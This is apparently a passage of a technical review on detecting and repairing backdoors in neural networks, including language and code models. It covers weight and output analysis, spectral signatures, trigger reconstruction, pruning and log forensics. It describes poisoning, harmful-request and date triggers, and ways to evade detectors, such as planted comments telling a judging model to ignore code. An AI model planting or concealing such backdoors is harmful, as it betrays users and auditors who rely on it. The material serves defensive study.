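SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the picture into regions, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time. If each machine processes one image at a time, checking a million images a day would take 29 machines running around the clock. Checking only the 10,000 images that STRIP flags would take one machine about seven hours. Video offers some scope to save time and reduce errors because the same object appears in many frames. In a test with a printed adversarial patch next to a banana, SentiNet flagged the patch in 93.7% of frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of frames without it. A majority vote over every ten frames corrected all the misses and false alarms.

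Abbasi and colleagues describe runtime defences as practical because a defender can add them to a system that is already running. STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP don't require the model's files. But these filters don't change the model, so the backdoor works again if someone copies the model to a device without the filter or switches the filter off to save time. A detected attack can warn the defender to withdraw the model, provided that the defender can distinguish it from a false alarm. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SCALE-UP neither removes the backdoor nor recovers the trigger, and they name trigger recovery as the next step.

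## Analysing a finished model without reconstructing its trigger

A runtime filter leaves the backdoor in the model, and trigger synthesis can take hours and still miss it. In post-hoc analysis, a defender judges the model from its weights, its answers to test inputs or its training data, without searching for a trigger. The defender can also try to remove any backdoor by altering the model, even if they never learn what activates it.

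### Statistics of the weights

Planting a backdoor changes some of a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of that change. Nobody can recognise backdoored weights by eye, so most detectors learn from reference models. The defender gathers many clean and backdoored models, computes the same statistics for each, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then scores the suspect model.

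Reese and colleagues describe a detector of this kind from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Its statistics include the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights, and measures of how lopsided or heavy-tailed their distribution is. It can compute these for a whole layer or for each channel, and the per-channel statistics may reveal a change that a layer-wide average would dilute. It also arranges a layer's weights as a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. The classifier is usually a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, both of which combine many small decision trees.

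The table shows the detector's results in seven rounds of TrojAI. The times cover all the models in a round.

| Models' task | ROC-AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | 9 to 12 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning (two rounds) | 0.99, 0.95 | 10 and 17 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |

The classifier's output is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a model has a backdoor. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes; lower is better. In the third malware round, the detector ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97. Giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69.

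A team at the University of California San Diego found a sign that requires no reference models. In most image classifiers, the last layer receives features that are zero or positive, multiplies them by a row of weights for each class, and adds up the results. A trigger that works on any image has to make the target class win whatever other features are present, so positive weights accumulate in that class's row. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For (invented) row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4, this gives

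Q = (2.4 − 1.2) / (2.4 − 0.9) = 0.8

which exceeds the usual 95% cutoff of 0.71 for five values. The result also identifies a likely target class, which most weight analysis doesn't. However, row sums vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so reference models still help in choosing the cutoff.

### Putting the neurons in order

The arbitrary order of neurons, which PSMA ignores by design, is also a problem for weight analysis. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes where the weights are stored but not the function the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points will therefore store similar features in different positions, and a classifier that compares them position by position will mostly pick up noise. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons deliberately.

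Some statistics avoid this problem. Swapping rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values or the mean or maximum of its entries. But these statistics discard much of the information in the individual weights. Another TrojAI detector keeps the weights and sorts them within each tensor, the block of numbers that holds all or part of a layer's weights. If one network has the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 and another has 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, both become −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9.

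This detector first selects the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored reference models, then the 1,000 best weights within them. It scores each weight by how far the ROC-AUC is from 0.5 when that weight is used alone, then trains a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on the selected weights. It can also rescale the tensors and subtract a reference model's weights beforehand.

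Whether sorting helps depends on how the models were made:

| Models | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch: small network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Trained from scratch: ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trained from scratch: vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned: MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned: ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
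| Fine-tuned: vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned models probably started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons were already in the same order and sorting destroyed the information in each weight's position. A defender therefore needs to know the model's history to choose the right version.

Sorting also reduced the number of reference models needed. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the detector reached an ROC-AUC above 0.95 after training on 20 models. It scored up to 0.99 even when the reference models had a checkerboard trigger and the test models had a watermark, or vice versa.

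### Why the signal fades in large models

These results come mostly from small models that can be compared with many closely related models. Reese and colleagues report that detection gets worse as models grow, and that the traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures.

Backdoors are harder to detect in the weights of a large model partly because the change can be spread across more of them. Suppose an attacker needs to raise a neuron's input by 10. With 100 incoming weights of equal effect, each must change by 0.1, but with 10,000, each must change by only 0.001. Ordinary weights are also smaller in a wide layer, but typically only about ten times smaller in this example, so the change is harder to distinguish from random variation. An easy task makes detection harder still, because a network with far more capacity than it needs has many weights that barely affect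 its normal work, and a backdoor can use those.

In a large model, more weights will also seem to indicate a backdoor by chance. Suppose a defender has 72 clean and 72 backdoored reference models and tests ten million weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the weights vary independently, about a thousand of them will still have an ROC-AUC of at least 0.69 or at most 0.31. Only more reference models can rule these out, and large models are expensive to train. Reese and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because architectures differ in how clearly they show a backdoor.

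The reference models must also resemble the suspect model. On one set of object detectors, the sorted and unsorted versions of the logistic regression scored 0.53 and 0.52, little better than guessing. A defender who downloads a large language model is unlikely to have dozens of clean and backdoored versions of it. Compressing a model can also change its weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor.

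Even a correct score gives the defender little to act on. It doesn't identify the trigger, it usually doesn't identify the target behaviour, and the defender can't use it to prove to a supplier that anything is wrong. Reese and colleagues suggest screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then running trigger synthesis on the suspicious ones.

### Judging a model by its answers

A classifier can also learn to detect backdoors from a model's outputs, without access to its weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) does this with a method called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender trains a set of clean and backdoored "shadow" models for the same task, sends them all the same queries, and joins each model's answers into a list of numbers. Another network, the meta-classifier, learns from these lists to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

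Clean and backdoored models might give the same outputs on ordinary queries, so MNTD trains the queries together with the meta-classifier to make the two kinds of shadow model easier to separate. This requires gradients only through the shadow models, which the defender owns. The defender needs only the suspect model's outputs on the finished queries.

The queries are not reconstructed triggers. They may reveal a general difference between clean and backdoored models without activating the suspect model's backdoor, so inspecting them would not show a defender what to filter out. The defender gets a score for the model, and the score's reliability depends on whether the shadow models contain backdoors similar to the real one.

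This kind of analysis worked well in a TrojAI test. The models were agents that had to cross a simulated world without stepping into lava, and some had backdoors. SRI, the research institute that also developed PSMA, measured how slight changes to an agent's view would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In SRI's example, parts of the view near the lava counted against moving there for a clean agent but not for a backdoored one. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a randomised version of the world without retuning. SRI didn't need a trigger because the backdoor had altered the agent's response to ordinary views. A backdoor that left those responses intact would be harder to detect this way.

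### Finding the poisoned training examples

A defender who trained the model in-house on someone else's data can look for poisoned examples in that data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) observes that a backdoored network gives ordinary and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it recognises a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign because it detects the square along with the features of stop signs. The activations in the last hidden layer should reflect this difference.

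The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the network's activations for all the examples with a given label, and compresses them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then divides the examples into two groups so that each example is close to the centre of its own group. If one group consists of poisoned examples, the defender can delete it and retrain.

But k-means returns two groups even if the data is clean, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender needs some way to tell whether the division means anything. One option is the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

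(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 0.8 for distances of 1 and 5, which suggests two separate groups, and 0.2 for distances of 4 and 5, which suggests that k-means split a single group in two.

Faint triggers, such as the *Overview*'s example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, don't separate the groups well. Natural triggers can also fail to separate them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared image sets containing natural triggers with clean sets and found that their silhouette scores overlapped, with many clean sets scoring higher.

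#### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) use a similar idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, but don't divide the examples into groups. They look for the direction in which the activations of one class vary most, because a small group of unusual examples can create a lot of variation along the line that separates it from the rest.

Let R(xᵢ) be the activations for example i, and let R̂ be their average over the n examples with the same label. The method places the differences R(xᵢ) − R̂ in a matrix with one row per example. The matrix's top right singular vector, v, is the direction of greatest variation. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

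τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

In an example with ten images and two activations per image, four clean images are at (2, 3), four more are at (2, 5), and two poisoned images are at (7, 4). The average is (3, 4), so the differences from it are (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (4, 0). The squared differences add up to 40 horizontally and 8 vertically, so v is the horizontal direction. Each clean image has a score of 1 and each poisoned image a score of 16.

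The defender must supply an upper limit, ε, on the number of poisoned examples in a class. The method removes the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores from every class and retrains the network from scratch. In the example, with ε set to two, the method would remove both poisoned images and one clean one.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

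where μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group, and ε now stands for the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.5%, they must be about 35 apart. The method may work below these distances, but the guarantee gets harder to meet as the attacker uses fewer examples.

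On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. The method often removed all the poisoned images. In the worst run they report, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining on the remaining data reduced the ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. Applying the same calculation to the raw pixels didn't work, because the images vary too much for the trigger to stand out.

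The defender receives a list of suspect examples, most of them clean. With ε set to 250, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Removing them did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy. The list doesn't show that there was an attack, since the method removes the same number of images from a clean dataset. But in the target class, up to two-thirds of the removed images would be poisoned, and a person looking through them might notice that the poisoned ones share a mark. That mark would be the attacker's own trigger, though a single discoloured pixel is easy to overlook.

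*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same calculation to models of program code, where attacks achieved an ASR of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned. The calculation works poorly when the activations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even when the search was restricted to the right class.

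### Repair without knowing the trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can't delete poisoned training examples and retrain, but they can still try to disrupt the backdoor by changing the weights, ideally without harming the model's performance on clean inputs.

Some neurons in a backdoored model may respond only to the trigger, as in the BadNets traffic-sign network. In fine-pruning, the defender therefore runs clean inputs through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the remaining network on clean data. The training restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary inputs. But a neuron that is inactive on a small clean sample may matter for rare inputs, and the plain weight pruning that TrojAI compared with PSMA seriously damaged clean models.

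Selective amnesia (SEAM), which a TrojAI team developed, makes the model forget nearly everything and then teaches it the normal task again. The defender first trains it on clean examples with random labels, which disrupts both the normal task and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores the normal task. Nothing in this set associates the trigger with the target class, so the backdoor should not return. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier defences on images and text, though the developers ran the evaluation themselves.

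The San Diego team's ETF-FT is less drastic. It replaces the last layer with fixed weights that treat all classes symmetrically, because the team had found that backdoors disrupt the symmetry that normally develops late in training. It then trains the earlier layers on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set.

A language model has no fixed list of labels to scramble, and retraining it broadly could damage many abilities. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the neurons that the backdoor needs. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They found that a trigger makes the model's activations on a harmful request resemble those on a harmless one. DeCNIP searches for tokens that have this effect, identifies the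 neurons most closely tied to it, and prunes them.

DeCNIP searches for something that acts like a trigger without being given the real one, so it falls between blind repair and trigger synthesis. Li and colleagues report that on six language models it reduced the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms, while intervening on 0.1% of the neurons and keeping an average of 97% of normal performance. A backdoor with an ASR of 66% would drop to about 3%. The search depends on comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it isn't clear how it would find a backdoor that inserts flaws into code after an innocent request.

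Li and colleagues also seem to overstate a claim behind the method, that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. Moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end reduced its success rate on Llama 2 from 66% to 18%. A defender who tests a repaired model with a trigger in only one position could therefore badly underestimate how much of the backdoor remains.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem. Repair can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that nothing is left. In late 2024, for example, the entry with the highest fidelity on TrojAI's leaderboard for repairing language models still had an average ASR of 66%. Another entry reduced the ASR to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four possible answers.

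NIST could measure these failures because it had the triggers. A defender who repairs a model blindly can check the repaired model's clean accuracy, but can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair, or tell whether there was a backdoor to remove.

### Tracing a harmful output to its source

If the backdoor has already done damage, the defender can use the harmful output as evidence. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, do this to find the poisoned training files behind a bad suggestion from a code-completion model. Their tool, CodeTracer, is for the company that fine-tuned the model and still has the training files. It needs the user's prompt and the model's completion, but not the trigger or any records of the training process.

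In one example, the model completes a function that displays a web page. The code it suggests imports a template library, jinja2, under another name and uses it in a way that could let an attacker run code on the server. CodeTracer traces the suggestion in three steps:

1. **Description.** A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a structured summary of the flaw, with a standard form of the unsafe code and ways to disguise it.
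2. **Search.** A second model converts the unsafe code and every function in the training files into vectors. CodeTracer ranks each file by its most similar function and keeps the top 500.
3. **Judgement.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for an attack that needs several variants of each file. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the traced files from the training data reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

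The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 0.00, but CodeTracer still flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. Deleting several dozen clean files from 80,000 does little harm, but accusing their authors of sabotage would be a serious mistake.

These errors are hard to avoid because the final step tests whether a file contains the same flaw, not whether the file caused the model's behaviour or whether someone planted it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three flaws are common in ordinary code. A careless programmer's file can therefore look just like an attacker's. A person could search the flagged files for a repeated comment or phrase that might be the trigger, but CodeTracer doesn't identify one itself.

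Attackers who know about CodeTracer can pad a malicious function with irrelevant code, or add comments telling the judging model to ignore it. Help Net Security reports that the miss rate stayed at a few percent under both attacks. CodeTracer is also vulnerable to fabricated complaints, because it assumes that the reported completion is genuine. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports before anyone acts on them.

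## What a reconstructed trigger lets a defender do

Trigger synthesis, unlike blind repair, gives a defender a trigger to test the model with. Developers of these methods argue that having this trigger justifies hours of computation. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, opens by attributing backdoors to the lack of transparency in neural networks, and it aims to determine both whether a trigger exists and what it looks like.

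In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that most tools for explaining a network describe how it handles examples the user already has, so they can't uncover a backdoor unless one of those examples contains the trigger. Synthesis doesn't need such an example because it builds the input from scratch. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

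The case for synthesis is that a defender who has a trigger can test it on new inputs, repair the model, filter incoming inputs, judge what the attacker intended, and search records for traces of the attack. Testing and most repair need only a trigger with a high ASR, whether or not it resembles the attacker's. Judging intent and searching records need a trigger that a person can recognise, or one close to the original. A search that rewards a high ASR may return a trigger unlike the attacker's, so evidence that synthesis helps with testing and repair doesn't show that it helps with the other uses.

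### Testing the trigger on fresh inputs

A defender can send the reconstructed trigger to a supplier who disputes that a model is backdoored. The supplier can stamp it onto new photographs, run the model and count how many go to the target class, without knowing how the defender found the trigger. With only an anomaly index, such as the 3.9 that Neural Cleanse gave one backdoored face-recognition network, the supplier would have to trust the number or study the method behind it.

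This test needs few inputs. If the trigger flips 95 of 100 fresh images, the true ASR probably lies between 89% and 98%. Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers worked about as well as the originals, which all had an ASR above 97.0%.

A high ASR alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, though, because even in a clean model, Neural Cleanse returns a patch for each class that flips nearly every image to that class. The supplier therefore also needs the trigger's size. On the traffic-sign network, the mask had a norm of 14.7, or about 1.4% of the image. A patch that small shouldn't override the rest of the image, and the supplier can compare its size with the patches the other classes need.

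In language models, a working trigger can be even weaker evidence of a planted one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026), planted backdoors in models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of these backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers then searched for the triggers of these backdoors with GCG, a standard gradient-based method for finding text that changes a model's answers. The text it found worked, but consisted of generic jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals without any backdoor. A defender who tested that text would measure a real ASR and learn that the model is insecure, but would also have to test a clean version of the model to find out whether the backdoor was responsible.

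The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. When a backdoor has a fixed output, BAIT recovers the target text without any hint of what it is, so Hughes and colleagues go too far in claiming that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Their claim is more convincing for a backdoor that slants a model's answers in favour of some company, because nobody can count successful attacks of that kind without knowing which company to look for.

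### Repairing the model

A defender with a working trigger can add it to clean inputs, keep the correct labels and train the model on the result. The model then learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning. They took 10% of the original training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of them, and trained each network for a single pass over the data. (For the network that recognises 65 people, they used the full training set because it was so small.)

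They then measured the attack success rate of the attacker's original trigger, which an ordinary defender couldn't do. They also repeated the training with the original trigger instead of the reconstructed one, and again with only clean images.

| Network | ASR before | After training with reconstructed trigger | After training with original trigger | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
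| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first four networks contain BadNets backdoors. Training on clean images alone hardly affected these, while adding the reconstructed trigger almost eliminated them. The last two networks come from Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly. Training on clean images alone removed most or all of these backdoors, so the reconstructed trigger made much less difference. The largest drop in accuracy on clean images was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs, and accuracy rose in all four face-recognition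 networks.

Unlearning worked even when the reconstructed trigger looked different from the original. For the network with the square trigger, the search returned a pattern in a different part of the image, with less than a tenth of the original's mask norm. Training on that pattern still reduced the original trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

Pruning the same network was much less successful. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. They attribute this to the two triggers activating the network's neurons differently. A defender who checked this repair with the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

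#### Repairing language classifiers

Shen and colleagues used triggers recovered by DBS to repair 60 language models, 20 for each of three tasks. Their training minimises

loss(clean input, correct answer) − loss(triggered input, target answer)

The minus sign means that the training makes the attacker's target less likely when the trigger is present.

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
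|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.980 | 0.051 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| Finding names in text | 0.957 | 0.032 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Question answering | 0.998 | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.720 |

Shen and colleagues summarise this as a fall in ASR from 0.987 to 0.058. The three starting values average 0.978, so 0.987 probably has two digits swapped. The final value is correct, and the improvement is large either way.

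However, the formula penalises the attacker's answer without rewarding the right one. This makes no difference with two sentiment labels, because a model that stops outputting "positive" has to output "negative". But a question-answering model could switch from the attacker's answer to another wrong one, and the ASR would still fall. Shen and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered inputs, which would show whether this happens.

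#### Several triggers, and triggers that vary

An attacker can plant several triggers for the same class. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers on traffic signs, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target. One round of search and repair removed only one of the nine backdoors. After three rounds, every trigger had an ASR below 5%. The researchers knew there were nine triggers, but a defender would have to repeat the process until the search found nothing more, and even then couldn't be sure that none remained.

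Reconstructed triggers can also differ from one run to the next. Gao and colleagues' 2020 review reports that repair becomes significantly less effective when the reconstructed trigger doesn't match the original. It describes MESA, a method that learns a distribution of working triggers and trains the model on many of them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* attributes some failures to reconstructed patterns that are larger and more scattered than the real trigger and reports that penalising size and roughness during the search helps.

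False alarms do less harm here than in most defences. When Wang and colleagues repaired classes that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A defender can therefore repair every suspicious class without first establishing whether anyone planted a backdoor in it. On a traffic-sign network with a separate backdoor for each of its 43 classes, repairing all of them reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

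#### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The defender adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. The difficulty is finding a vector that disables the backdoor without changing the model's other behaviour.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored language models with up to eight billion parameters. They built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work on linear probes, which had detected triggered prompts almost perfectly. Pushing the activations along that direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions. Evidently, a direction can reveal when a backdoor is active without controlling it.

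A direction built from the real trigger worked better, but Harabor and colleagues point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger in practice. Trigger synthesis is one way to reconstruct it. A reconstructed trigger might produce a less useful direction, just as it was less useful to Wang and colleagues for pruning the face-recognition network. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender should read some of those answers before calling a repair harmless.

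### Filtering incoming inputs

A trigger filter can protect a model while its owner prepares a repair. To build one, Wang and colleagues found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. Their filter measured the average activation of those neurons on each new image and flagged the image if the average exceeded a threshold, which the defender can set using clean images. The system can reject a flagged image or give it a safe default label, which would suit a car that has to react to a road sign.

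At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on each of the four BadNets networks. It missed 4.3% on one of the Trojan Attack networks and 28.5% on the other, where the reconstructed triggers activated the important neurons only about half as strongly as the originals.

These results don't show that a filter for one known trigger raises fewer false alarms than STRIP. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a service with a million inputs a day would get 50,000 false alarms, five times as many as with STRIP set to 1%. A stricter threshold might work for some triggers, since the filter missed fewer than 0.01% of triggered images at the same 5% rate when Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of random colours. But on the Trojan Attack networks, the filter missed far more triggered images once the false-alarm rate dropped below 5%.

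For text, the obvious filter blocks any prompt that contains the recovered phrase, but it works only if that phrase closely matches what the attacker sends. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers identified tolerance for partial or approximate triggers as one sign of a backdoor. A variant of the phrase could therefore pass the filter and still activate the backdoor. Blocking every fragment that works is also impractical. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, this would mean blocking every vertical bar, and therefore tables and a good deal of program code.

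### Judging what the trigger is for

Two triggers with the same attack success rate can pose very different risks. Anyone can attack the BadNets stop-sign detector by putting a yellow sticker on a stop sign. A faint pattern that changes each pixel by a few brightness levels is harder to use, because the attacker probably needs access to the digital image. No anomaly score captures this difference, but a person can work it out by looking at the trigger.

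Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast a trigger such as "the year is 2028" with one such as "the prompt ends in abc123". Somebody has to add the string to a prompt to activate the string trigger, but the date trigger would activate for every user whose prompt includes the date, without further action by the attacker. A company that found the date trigger in a deployed model would know roughly how long it had to replace the model.

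A readable trigger also lets a person dismiss harmless findings. Hughes and colleagues point out that adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt makes a language model switch to Spanish, which is much like what a backdoor does. A scanner that looks only for short phrases with large effects might well flag it, but any reader would recognise it as an instruction the model is supposed to follow.

Some triggers can cause errors without an attacker. Casper and colleagues made an image classifier label pictures containing a fork as cicadas by relabeling photographs that happened to include one. The backdoor worked on only 30.8% of such pictures, but it would activate on ordinary photographs of dinner tables. If a defender saw something fork-like in the reconstructed trigger, they could test the model on kitchen photographs. According to Reese and colleagues, an attacker can exploit natural triggers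 just as they would a planted one, and some of TrojAI's methods for finding backdoors can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect reconstructed triggers by hand when the outlier test fails. This assumes that people recognise what they see, which Casper and colleagues give two reasons to doubt. Machine-generated features are often hard to describe, and even a recognisable one may affect the network through a pattern the viewer doesn't notice. For example, a picture may look like a fork while the network responds to something in its texture.

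To separate these explanations, the defender can paste a photograph of a real fork onto other images and see whether the predictions change. SNAFUE, a method from Casper and colleagues, searches for natural images, rather than generated patterns, that change predictions when pasted into other images.

### Searching data and logs

An investigator who knows the trigger can search the training data for it, and perhaps find out who supplied the poisoned examples and when. They can also search a service's logs to see whether anyone has already used the backdoor. Many of the files that CodeTracer flags are false positives, so the investigator could start with the flagged files that contain the trigger.

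Searching logs for past use of a backdoor requires the most accurate reconstruction, because the logs contain the attacker's own trigger rather than other text that also activates the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues measured how often different methods recovered the planted trigger from their backdoored language models. GCG never recovered it. Neither did a modified version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal signal for refusing a request, although it found more effective jailbreaks. An investigator who searched the logs for the text either version produced would probably have found nothing and might have concluded that nobody had used the backdoor.

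A third method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. It tests individual tokens, using second derivatives (how the gradient changes) to measure how much each token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger would disconnect those weights from the decision to refuse, while an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken their effect.

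Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because it takes its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. Some of that text comes from the attacker's training examples, so an investigator may get the trigger and the wording around it, and can search for both.

The records may also be unavailable. Hughes and colleagues expect a competent attacker to delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to the data. Server logs are easier to keep, but they cover only one operator's service and don't record what happens when someone downloads a backdoored model and runs it privately. Exact searches of logs also miss the partial triggers that defeat exact filters, so an investigator should search for fragments too and expect more irrelevant results.

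### When the search finds nothing

A working trigger proves that the model has a weakness, even if the method that found it was poor, because anyone can repeat the test. It may not prove that someone planted the weakness, but a company deciding whether to deploy the model often doesn't need to know that. A failed search is much harder to interpret. The model may be clean, the search may have got stuck, or the trigger may be of a kind the search can't represent, such as an image warp.

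Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository have backdoors, and that a scanner raises no false alarms and catches 88% of the backdoors it was designed for, roughly the rate at which Bullwinkel and colleagues detected backdoors with a fixed output sentence. If every backdoor in the repository is the kind the scanner was designed for, a model that passes the scan has about a 0.12% chance of being backdoored. If only half of them are, the chance is about 0.56%, so passing the scan lowers the risk by less than half. Attackers can read about scanners before choosing a trigger, so the share of backdoors that a scanner can find may be much smaller than half.

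Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He recommends comparing a model's weights with the original ones, which works only if a trustworthy original exists. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), apparently the full paper on the benchmark that Hughes and colleagues describe, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. A defender may therefore have good reason to distrust a model but no trigger to test.

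An exhaustive search can rule out some triggers, but only within narrow limits. A defender could put each of 150,000 tokens in front of 100 prompts and check every answer for one particular behaviour. At a thousand tests per second, this would take about four hours. If no token produced the behaviour, the defender could rule out single-token triggers that reliably produce it when placed in front of those prompts, but a three-token trigger could still exist.

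## How far reconstructed triggers can be read and trusted

Even a successful search can produce a misleading result. The reconstructed trigger may look like noise, or it may clearly show something the attacker never used.

### One backdoor, many triggers

Poisoned training rewards a network for responding to the attacker's trigger but rarely penalises it for responding to similar patterns. Suppose the trigger is a white square of three by three pixels, and the network has learned to output the target class whenever at least five of those nine pixels are white. Of the 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white patterns of this size, 256 activate the backdoor, and only one of those is the attacker's. A search that penalises mask size will make five pixels white and leave the rest uncovered. There are 126 such patterns, and which one the search finds depends on its random starting point. It will never return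 the full square, because that is the largest pattern that works.

Real networks behave similarly. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3×3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran the search repeatedly from different starting points. The results formed a continuous range of patterns, many with a higher ASR than the attacker's own trigger. A search that rewards a high ASR can therefore move away from the original trigger even if it starts nearby.

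Qiao and colleagues show several networks in which the reconstructed trigger looked little like the planted one. In one, the attacker's trigger was a checkerboard, but the backdoor also responded to the inverted checkerboard, with black and white swapped, and to various patterns in between. They picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often a reconstruction looks different from the planted trigger.

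Their method, MESA, tries to recover the whole range. It trains a generator, G, that turns random noise, z, into triggers, and minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − αI

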